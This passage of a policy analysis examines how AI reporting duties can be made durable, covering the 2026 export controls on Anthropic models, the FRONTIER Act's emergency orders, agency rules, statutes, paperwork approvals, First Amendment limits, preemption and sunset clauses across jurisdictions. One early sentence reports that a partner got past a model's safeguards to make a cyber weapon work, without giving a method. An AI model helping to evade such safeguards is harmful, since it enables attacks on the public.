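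The administration says it acted against a specific danger. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter warned of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the test had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find.

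Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

The charge of de facto licensing describes how companies now behave better than it describes the law. Two weeks after seeing what happened to a competitor, OpenAI had good reason to accept the government's request, although it might have agreed anyway. The June order contains no penalty for refusing, and the government used its export power against only one company. Still, developers had no published criteria and no way to appeal, both of which an ordinary licensing system would provide. The Center for American Progress does not oppose all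 such powers and wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

### An emergency power built to end

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to put the factual basis for the order in writing and say what would end it. If the company could fix the problem, the order would have to describe the fix.

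The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would last at most 45 days. It would end sooner if a final order replaced it, or seven days after the Secretary ruled on the company's request for a hearing.

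Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, and if it waits until that day, the Secretary must rule by 10 April. The order lapses on 15 April in any case. If the company requests a hearing on 2 March instead, the ruling is due by 1 April and the order lapses no later than 8 April, so asking early can shorten the suspension. At the hearing, the Secretary must present the evidence and prove that it is adequate.

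To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. If the Secretary misses that deadline, a second provisional order against the same conduct requires materially different facts. A final order issued on 15 April lapses 90 days later, on 14 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to another 90 days, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.

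The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so an order could in theory last for years, like the emergency over Iran. But each renewal would require written reasons, whereas under the National Emergencies Act the president has to say only that the emergency continues. A federal court could review those reasons and strike down the renewal as arbitrary. If officials kept copying last quarter's finding into the new order, a company could challenge that finding in court. The Secretary would also have to lift the order early if the risk ended, and send Congress a copy of every order and renewal within three days.

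The weakest point is the first 45 days, because no court could review a provisional order before a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A company that lost a month of sales to a mistaken order might never get a ruling if the Secretary let the order lapse. Meanwhile, violating the order would cost up to $10 million a day.

Section 8 would also be the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another letter like the one to Anthropic, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and a future Secretary could argue that export controls against foreign intelligence services have a different purpose. A court would then have to decide whether the risk of catastrophe was a "substantial part" of the reason for the controls.

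### Why a duty to report needs a different clock

The short deadlines make sense for an order to stop a model. Every day of a suspension costs the company money and deprives customers of the model, and the danger may disappear once the company repairs a safeguard. The government also knows which model it is concerned about and why. If the government cannot show after 90 days that the danger remains, the company should be able to resume.

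A reporting duty costs a company far less than a typical emergency measure, because the company only has to spend staff time on the answers. The government asks for reports because it does not know which model will be dangerous. If it had to find an imminent risk before renewing the duty, it would need some of the information that the reports are meant to provide. The duty would also lapse after a quarter in which nothing alarming happened, even though officials need reports from quiet quarters to recognise an unusual one.

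The deadlines would also leave gaps in the reporting record. On the filing calendar that Commerce proposed in 2024, a duty that began on 15 April and lasted 90 days would lapse on 14 July, the day before the next notices were due. If developers reported two security breaches in the first quarter, three in the second and nine in the fourth, but did not have to report for the third, officials could not tell whether breaches had jumped suddenly or had been rising since summer. A developer could also start and finish a training run during the gap, and the government might never learn about it unless the renewed law required reports for the missing months.

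The FRONTIER Act reflects part of this difference. It requires Commerce to use ordinary notice-and-comment procedure for regulations, including those on reports, but lets the Secretary issue emergency orders much faster. An emergency power can still be useful for a single urgent questionnaire, for example to find out from every developer whether a newly discovered attack works on its models. A single incident report can also be valuable, but incidents are unpredictable, so the duty to report them has to be in force at all times.

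## By what legal route can a reporting duty be made permanent?

A duty that must always be in force needs a legal basis that no official can remove on short notice. Governments can choose among six kinds of instrument, which differ in who can end them, how long that takes, and whether anyone has to give a reason.

| Instrument | Who can end it | How fast | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Any signatory, for itself | At once | None |
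| Executive order | The president | In a day | None |
| Agency rule | The agency, with a new rule; Congress | Often a year or more for the agency, weeks or months for Congress if the rule is recent | A reasoned explanation from the agency, none from Congress |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Usually months or years | None |
| State statute | The state's legislature and governor; Congress, by preempting it | Weeks, if the votes are there | None |
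| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Usually many months | A statement of reasons |

Courts can also strike down any of these except the accord, which has no legal force to begin with.

### Promises and orders

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promised to bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. Reports under the accord go to that committee, not to the government or the public.

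Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. On 3 December the signatories agreed with officials to hire an auditor by the end of the year, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

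The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that such commitments can still shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. If someone sued Microsoft for negligence over a model, a court might ask why it had no outside auditor when six competitors had promised to hire one. But the lawsuit would come after the harm, and it would not give officials a report.

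An executive order binds the president's own agencies. It can require a company to report only if a statute gives the president that power, and a later president can revoke it with a signature, as happened to the 2023 order.

### Agency rules

An agency that wants to repeal a finished rule generally has to repeat the notice-and-comment procedure it used to make the rule, and courts can check its reasons. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Reagan administration dropped the rule because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone.

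The standard for repealing a reporting rule is not very high. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court held that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. It must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, with a fuller explanation if it now contradicts its earlier findings. An agency repealing an AI reporting rule would have to explain why it no longer needs information it once called necessary. This would be harder if the reports had revealed serious incidents, since opponents of the repeal could cite those incidents in court.

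Officials can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it, and courts seldom review that decision. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, and to skip public comment wherever they could claim "good cause", so the comment requirement protects a rule only to the extent that courts enforce it.

Congress can remove a recent rule faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, by passing a resolution of disapproval within roughly 60 working days of receiving the rule. The resolution can't be filibustered, so it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Once the president signs it, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a later statute allows it. Presidents veto resolutions against their own agencies'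 rules, so the Act matters mostly after the presidency changes party. Rules from the last months of an outgoing administration get a new review period in the next Congress, and in 2017 Congress used this period to strike down more than a dozen of them.

In early 2025, the Congressional Review Act let the new Congress strike down rules completed since August 2024. The Commerce Department proposed its rule requiring quarterly AI reports in September 2024, so Congress could have struck down any final version. Commerce would then have needed a new statute to issue a similar rule, even under a later president. It never finished the rule, so it kept the option of issuing one later. An administration that wants a reporting rule to survive therefore has to complete it by about the summer of an election year.

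A rule also depends on the statute that authorizes it. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, and told judges to find the best reading themselves. The Court added that Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance with a word like "appropriate".

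The Defense Production Act lets the president seek information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administering it, so officials would probably keep some freedom over which questions to ask. But a judge would now decide independently whether "national defense" covers a chatbot's ability to help with biology. This makes the Act, which was not written with AI in mind, a riskier basis for a permanent duty than it used to be. A new statute that plainly authorizes the reports would largely avoid the problem.

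### What a federal statute can and cannot secure

No Congress can bind a later one. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature can repeal whatever an earlier one had the power to enact. A clause forbidding repeal of an AI reporting law before 2040 would not prevent repeal, because the Congress of 2030 could repeal that clause along with the rest of the law.

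A statute tends to last because repealing it requires passing another one, which is difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections left Democrats with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. These majorities are large by recent standards, but they are still four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster and, with every member voting, 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of overriding a veto. Supporters of a federal reporting duty therefore need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans. If they succeeded, opponents would later face the same obstacles to repeal.

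A statute can still lose most of its effect without a vote in Congress. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed at the start of 2021, required millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. The Act had no expiry date, but it let the Treasury exempt other kinds of company if their reports would not serve the public interest. In March 2025 the Treasury used this power to exempt every company formed in the United States. That left the duty only on foreign companies registered to do business there, a tiny fraction of the original number.

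If Congress leaves it to an agency to decide which AI companies must report, a later administration can exempt almost all of them. A more durable statute would specify which companies must report, what they must report, the deadline and the penalty, leaving only details to the agency. Such a statute would be harder to adjust, because Congress itself would have to correct any mistake in those terms.

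### State and EU law

States are a useful second route because a state law does not need the agreement of the president or Congress. But one party often controls both a state's legislature and its governorship, and it can then change a law quickly.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 included broad disclosure duties and had no expiry date, but its original version never took effect. The AI company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*). On 14 May, before any ruling, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuit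 was probably not the only reason for the change, since the legislature had already postponed the law once.

An EU regulation is harder to undo. Only the European Commission can propose its repeal, and the Parliament and the Council must both agree. Council approval normally takes the votes of 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The repeal must also state its reasons, as the EU treaties require of any legal act. The AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one based in California, so its reporting duty would remain even if an American president ended every federal one. However, the US government would have no right to see the confidential information that companies reported to the EU.

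### The three-year clock on federal forms

A federal reporting duty with no expiry date can still depend on an approval that expires. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Section 3507(g) of title 44 of the U.S. Code limits each approval to three years.

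Suppose OMB approves a quarterly AI safety form on 1 March 2027. The approval can last until 1 March 2030 at most. To renew it, the agency must apply by 31 December 2029, after asking the public whether the form is still needed and how much work it causes. This comment period is usually 60 days, so the agency has to start by about 1 November. After the application, the public gets another 30 days to comment, and OMB has 60 days to decide, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) explains.

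The U.S. Congress' *Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995* (1995) also requires the agency to explain to OMB how it has used the information. An agency that had filed three years of AI safety reports without reading them would struggle to do so. Renewal therefore acts as a small review clause for almost every federal form.

If the approval lapses, the form no longer has a valid control number, and under the Act's "public protection" provision nobody can be penalized for ignoring it. Agencies reported more than 800 lapses and other violations in the 1998 fiscal year but 15 in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA)*.

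ACUS's *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a guide from the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, explains that the provision does not stop the government from penalizing people who ignore a duty imposed by statute, with or without a control number. Several appeals courts have agreed, mostly in cases about unfiled tax returns. ACUS could find only two cases in which the provision worked as a defence, both prosecutions of people who had mined on Forest Service land without filing a plan of operations.

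The clock matters most for duties that an agency creates, whether in a rule or in a survey like the one Commerce sent developers in January 2024. It also covers rules that make companies publish information or keep records, but not investigations of a particular company, certain intelligence activities, or anything that California or the EU requires. A reporting duty that Congress writes into the statute itself should survive a lapse, but if Congress only tells an agency to design a report, a company would have a better argument that the missing number excuses it from reporting.

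The Paperwork Reduction Act covers requests for information from ten or more "persons", and there may be fewer frontier AI developers than that. Commerce's estimate is zero to 15 companies. OMB's regulations mostly settle the question by treating any reporting requirement in a generally applicable rule as involving ten or more persons, and they presume the same of a survey addressed to a whole industry. A questionnaire sent to three named developers would probably fall outside the Act.

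Under its guidelines, OMB also will not normally approve a form that is due more often than quarterly, or one that allows less than 30 days for a written answer, unless the agency shows a special need. Commerce's proposed quarterly notices and 30-day answers fit these limits exactly. A federal rule that required incident reports within 72 hours might need an exception, though the agency could easily explain why a report of a stolen model cannot wait a month. For sudden dangers, OMB can skip the comment periods and approve a form for up to 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 44 Public Printing and Documents*.

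The paperwork is trivial by federal standards. Commerce estimated that its AI survey would take 5,000 hours a year, about one two-millionth of the 10.34 billion hours that OMB reported for all federal forms in fiscal year 2022. The greater danger is political, because a president who dislikes an agency's reporting rule does not have to repeal it if the agency fails to apply to OMB for renewal. OMB can also refuse to renew, but for an existing rule it must publish its reasons and tell the agency to reconsider the form through a new rulemaking.

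Independent commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), can overrule an OMB refusal by majority vote, but the Commerce Department cannot. Congress has also exempted particular forms from the Act, and it could do the same for AI reports.

### No money, or nobody to read the reports

A legislature can leave a duty in force but refuse to fund it. Congress often does this with a rider, a sentence in a yearly spending law that forbids an agency to use its money for a given purpose. From late 2015 on, such riders stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from finishing a rule on disclosure of companies' political spending, although the commission kept its legal authority to issue one.

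Staff cuts are less visible. An agency may still collect AI safety reports after losing the few people who can tell a worrying test result from a routine one. Companies would keep filing but would soon notice that nobody asked follow-up questions.

Reports that companies must publish are less exposed to this problem. If a California office stopped reading the frameworks that SB 53 requires, journalists, researchers and competitors still could. They could not do the same for the law's quarterly summaries on internal use, which are confidential. A drafter who expects budget cuts should therefore make as much of the report public as security allows. But publication is also the part of the duty most likely to raise First Amendment objections.

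### When a report becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts still uphold most of the many reporting requirements that American companies face. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts have since disagreed about how far this lenient test applies beyond advertising. When it does not apply, the government may have to show that the disclosure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

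In 2024, California lost two important cases over online platforms in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. One of them, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concerned AB 587, a state law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. The court found that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company state its views on contentious subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

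In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a duty to assess whether an online service might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce that risk. Companies had to give these assessments to the state's attorney general on request. The court applied its strictest test even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential, so confidentiality alone does not protect a reporting duty.

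Some of the disclosures SB 53 requires are legally safe because they state facts, such as a model's release date or the theft of its weights. Requiring a developer to explain how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe is legally riskier, because the answer is an opinion and companies disagree strongly about such risks. A challenger would compare these assessments with the ones in *NetChoice*.

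Unlike California's platform laws, which concerned lawful speech that the state wanted companies to reconsider, SB 53 concerns mass deaths and billion-dollar damage. It also lets each developer choose its own methods and limits. A court could reasonably treat it more like a rule on chemical plants than one on content moderation, though this is less certain for tests of what a model will tell its users. The requirements for factual reports and incident reports seem fairly likely to survive a legal challenge, and a prudent legislature would draft them to remain in force if a court struck down the rest.

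xAI argued that the disclosure requirements in Colorado's law compelled it to speak, but the legislature replaced the law before the court decided, so no ruling on it will help settle that question. The Justice Department's complaint instead argued, on equal protection grounds, that the law required discrimination.

### Federal preemption of state duties

Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), was an attempt to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress, and it specifically covered reporting duties. Section 4 required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution. Section 6 directed the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding, after Commerce published its list, on whether to adopt a federal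 reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order also led the Justice Department to set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. Its lawyers were to argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. In November the department made this work part of a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

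None of this displaces a state law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force's position with airline deregulation, where Congress expressly barred the states from regulating prices and routes. The task force has to persuade a judge in each case. In July, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast. A policy statement has no force of law in any case, and it is hard to see how SB 53's ban on false safety claims conflicts with a federal ban on deception.

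An FCC standard would be a more serious threat, because a valid federal regulation can preempt state law. But the FCC would need a statute that gives it power over AI models, and its main statute concerns communications by wire and radio. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to the FCC's view that this statute covers a developer's safety reports. The decision therefore makes it harder for a president to use an old statute either to impose AI reporting or to preempt state reporting laws.

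The federal government may have more success against state AI laws by withholding money than by suing. Section 5 of the order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allows. It also told agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws while the grant lasts. A state that accepted would keep its reporting law on the books, but developers could ignore it for several years. Courts might object that Congress never attached such conditions to the money, but a state that needs the grant may not want to wait for a ruling.

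Congress could end the uncertainty with a preemption statute, and Lau and colleagues note that the House sponsor of the leading bill now wants to displace only weaker state laws. But if the statute's federal reporting duty expired after five years and its ban on state duties did not, developers would no longer have to report to either the federal government or the states.

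## What do current AI laws and bills say about expiry and review?

Most frontier AI laws have no end date. Reporting duties in California, New York, the European Union and South Korea last until legislators amend or repeal them, though officials must revisit the subject at set intervals. Expiry dates appear mainly in federal bills. Utah has also put one on an AI law, but that law covers consumer protection, not frontier models.

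| Law or bill | Duty | Expiry date | Who reviews, and how often | What the review can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | None | Department of Technology, yearly from 1 January 2027 | Nothing directly; it advises the Legislature on definitions |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's, plus registration | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly | The office can write rules to carry out the law |
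| EU, AI Act | Technical documentation, notices and incident reports | None | European Commission, by 2 August 2029, then every four years | Nothing directly; the Commission can propose amendments |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Results of safety measures for large models | None | Science ministry, through a national AI plan every three years | The government can change the compute threshold by decree |
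| Utah, AI Policy Act | Telling consumers that they are dealing with AI | July 2027, postponed from May 2025 | State AI office, yearly | Nothing directly; it advises legislators |
| US, Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | Three years after enactment, by press accounts | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, yearly | Nothing directly; it advises Congress |
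| US, FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | None | Commerce Department, yearly for framework rules | Commerce can rewrite those rules |
| US, AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Information and model access for government tests | Seven years after enactment | Energy Department, with a plan due in 360 days | Nothing directly; it advises Congress |

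### Yearly advice in California and a repeal date in Utah

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the Legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider the views of academics, companies and open-source developers, and it should follow any federal definition that suits the purposes of the state law.

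The department cannot change the definitions itself. Suppose it advises in January 2027 that the revenue threshold for large developers should fall from $500 million to $250 million. Even if the Legislature acted that year, the lower threshold would normally not apply before 2028, because most California statutes take effect on the following 1 January. If the Legislature did not act, the department could only repeat its advice a year later.

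This review covers who has to report, but not what they report. Two other yearly reports begin in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise the safety incidents it hears about, and the Attorney General will summarise whistleblower reports. SB 53 does not require anyone to check whether the published frameworks, or the confidential summaries on internal use, have helped officials.

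SB 53 also allows a federal rule to replace its incident-reporting requirement without that requirement expiring. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is roughly equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers can then follow that rule instead. If the federal rule later falls below that standard, the office must withdraw the designation, and the state requirement would then apply again without a new vote in the Legislature.

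New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services. The office publishes a yearly report and can write rules to carry out the law, so it can correct some problems itself, while California's Department of Technology has to persuade legislators. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

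Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 requires some businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. The legislature originally set the law to be repealed in May 2025, after about a year. In their early 2025 session, legislators postponed the repeal to July 2027 and narrowed when businesses have to disclose their use of AI. The deadline may have encouraged them to revise the law, though they meet every year and could have revised it anyway. Their regular session lasts only about seven weeks at the start of the year, so unless they hold a special session, they have to decide on another extension by early March 2027.

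A separate Utah bill, HB 286, would have brought the state's rules closer to California's by requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

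### European powers that renew themselves

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. It also requires a yearly review, but only of the Act's lists of banned practices and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment. General-purpose models are on neither list. The Commission must also assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office, its unit that supervises those models, has enough powers and resources.

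By the 2029 date, the Commission will have had three years of enforcement to study, since its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. If it finds that the reporting duties need changing, it can propose an amendment.

However, Article 97 delegates to the Commission the power to update parts of the Act by itself for only five years at a time, starting on 1 August 2024. These parts include the compute threshold and the list of technical documents that developers must prepare. The delegation renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. The Commission must report on the delegation by about 1 November 2028, and the Parliament or the Council then has until about 1 May 2029 to object.

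Unlike an ordinary sunset clause, this one extends the power if nobody acts. If the Parliament objected, developers would still have to report, and the threshold and the list of documents would stay the same until the EU amended the Act. The deadline for objecting is awkward because it falls three months before the Commission's evaluation of the whole Act is due.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks and to report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The government can amend the decree at any time without a vote in the National Assembly, and so change who has to report. The ministry must also write a new national AI plan every three years, when officials can reconsider these requirements.

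A general South Korean statute on regulation requires ministries to give new rules either an expiry date or a re-examination date, normally within five years, unless there is a clear reason for a rule to continue indefinitely. A ministry that wants to keep collecting reports can avoid the risk of a lapse by choosing re-examination.

### A three-year federal draft

The leading proposal in the US Congress began with a three-year limit. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors to check it. The draft copied California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports. It also gave a legal basis to the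 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already works with developers voluntarily. CAISI would have licensed the auditors and received their findings.

Section 121 of the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people and businesses used AI, and could have applied general laws to developers. The restriction would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

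The reporting duties may also have been set to end, but this is less certain. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the transparency and auditing requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the draft gave an end date only for the preemption.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) also set an expiry date for the section creating CAISI, which "shall terminate" three years after enactment. This would have weakened the duties even if companies had still owed reports in the fourth year, because the office meant to read them and license the auditors would have lost its legal basis. The draft authorised $100 million a year for this work from 2027 to 2029 only, though CAISI could also have charged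 fees.

The three-year period would have started at enactment, well before the first frameworks appeared. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, companies would have had until 1 January 2028 to publish their frameworks, and the law would have expired on 1 January 2030. Committees would probably have had to start work on a renewal during 2029, with little more than a year of published frameworks to judge from.

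The same draft would have extended the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 until 2035. That law protects companies from antitrust suits when they share information about cyber threats. Sharing is voluntary and companies are used to the law, which may explain why the sponsors were willing to extend it for so much longer.

The three-year limit on preemption also had a political purpose. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after a five-year compromise collapsed just before the vote. Broadband Breakfast interpreted the shorter limit and the added duties for developers as the sponsors' attempt to make the trade-off acceptable.

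It did not satisfy many opponents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters, while the consumer group Public Citizen, the digital rights group Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation criticised its preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

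### The July bill has no end date

The draft covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it into smaller bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026; LegiScan).

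The bill sorts developers into tiers. Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model it releases and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. The highest tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. A licensed outside organisation would assess whether these companies' safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

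The 22 July text of the U.S. House bill sets no expiry date for any of these duties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. Unlike California's Department of Technology, the Under Secretary could then change those requirements by regulation. The bill also requires a review of the coverage thresholds at least every two years.

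The Under Secretary would send Congress a report every year, starting by 1 January 2028, with anonymised information about incidents reported by developers and the public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report yearly on the market for outside assessors, including whether there were enough of them and whether they were independent of the AI industry. Congress would also receive a report twice a year on emergency orders to restrict models.

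A committee member who read all three reports would know how many incidents companies had reported and whether those companies could find an assessor. The member might not learn whether the safety frameworks had changed any company's behavior, because none of the reports has to cover that.

The July bill's ban on state laws has no end date, but it is narrower than the June bill's. It covers only "new substantive obligations" on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate developers on other matters, and could protect minors even where doing so affected developers.

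A state might argue that a law it had already passed does not impose "new" obligations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the bill's preemption clause. The dispute would matter as soon as the bill became law, because the clause has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. For up to a year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement before the federal one came due.

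The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no three-year limit on preemption, but some accounts still attribute one to the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the bill at a conference on 1 December. Saxena's September article also describes the three-year clause, but as part of the original draft. Opponents who object that states would have to wait until 2030 understate the problem, because under the July text states would have to wait until Congress changed the law.

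The sponsors have given a reason for narrowing the preemption clause but apparently not for removing its end date. A press release on Capitol Releases says that they revised the draft over seven weeks of feedback "to narrow its preemption of state law" and to sharpen the provisions on audits and reports. Trahan's office describes the new clause as matching the functions the federal law would take over. The narrower scope may explain the removal. The June draft would have taken away states' power over all laws aimed at model development, even on subjects where it set no federal rule, so an end date limited the damage. Because the July version would have displaced state power mainly where a permanent federal duty existed, the sponsors may have thought the time limit was no longer necessary.

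The reaction to the new bill also suggests that breadth had been a larger problem than duration. Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June clause, supported the FRONTIER Act, according to another release on Capitol Releases. It evidently preferred a narrow bill with permanent preemption to a broad one that lasted three years, though the stronger audit provisions may have helped persuade it.

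### Trahan's revision after the election

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the separate AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. Democrats won the House in the November election and will take control in January, so Trahan will need Republican votes less there, but a Senate filibuster or Trump's veto could still block any bill.

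On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised that the full text would follow (Targeted News Service). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the text had still not appeared. According to the summary, the new version would replace the ban on state duties with "floor preemption", which preserves state laws that protect the public more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that it would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

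It may be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours, rather than the 72 in the July federal bill, but only for incidents in which someone had died. The state law would require faster reports but cover far fewer incidents, and it would exclude thefts of model weights unless someone was killed. A court or an official would have to decide whether it was more protective as a whole, or compare the two laws one provision at a time. Broadband Breakfast also raises the question of who would decide.

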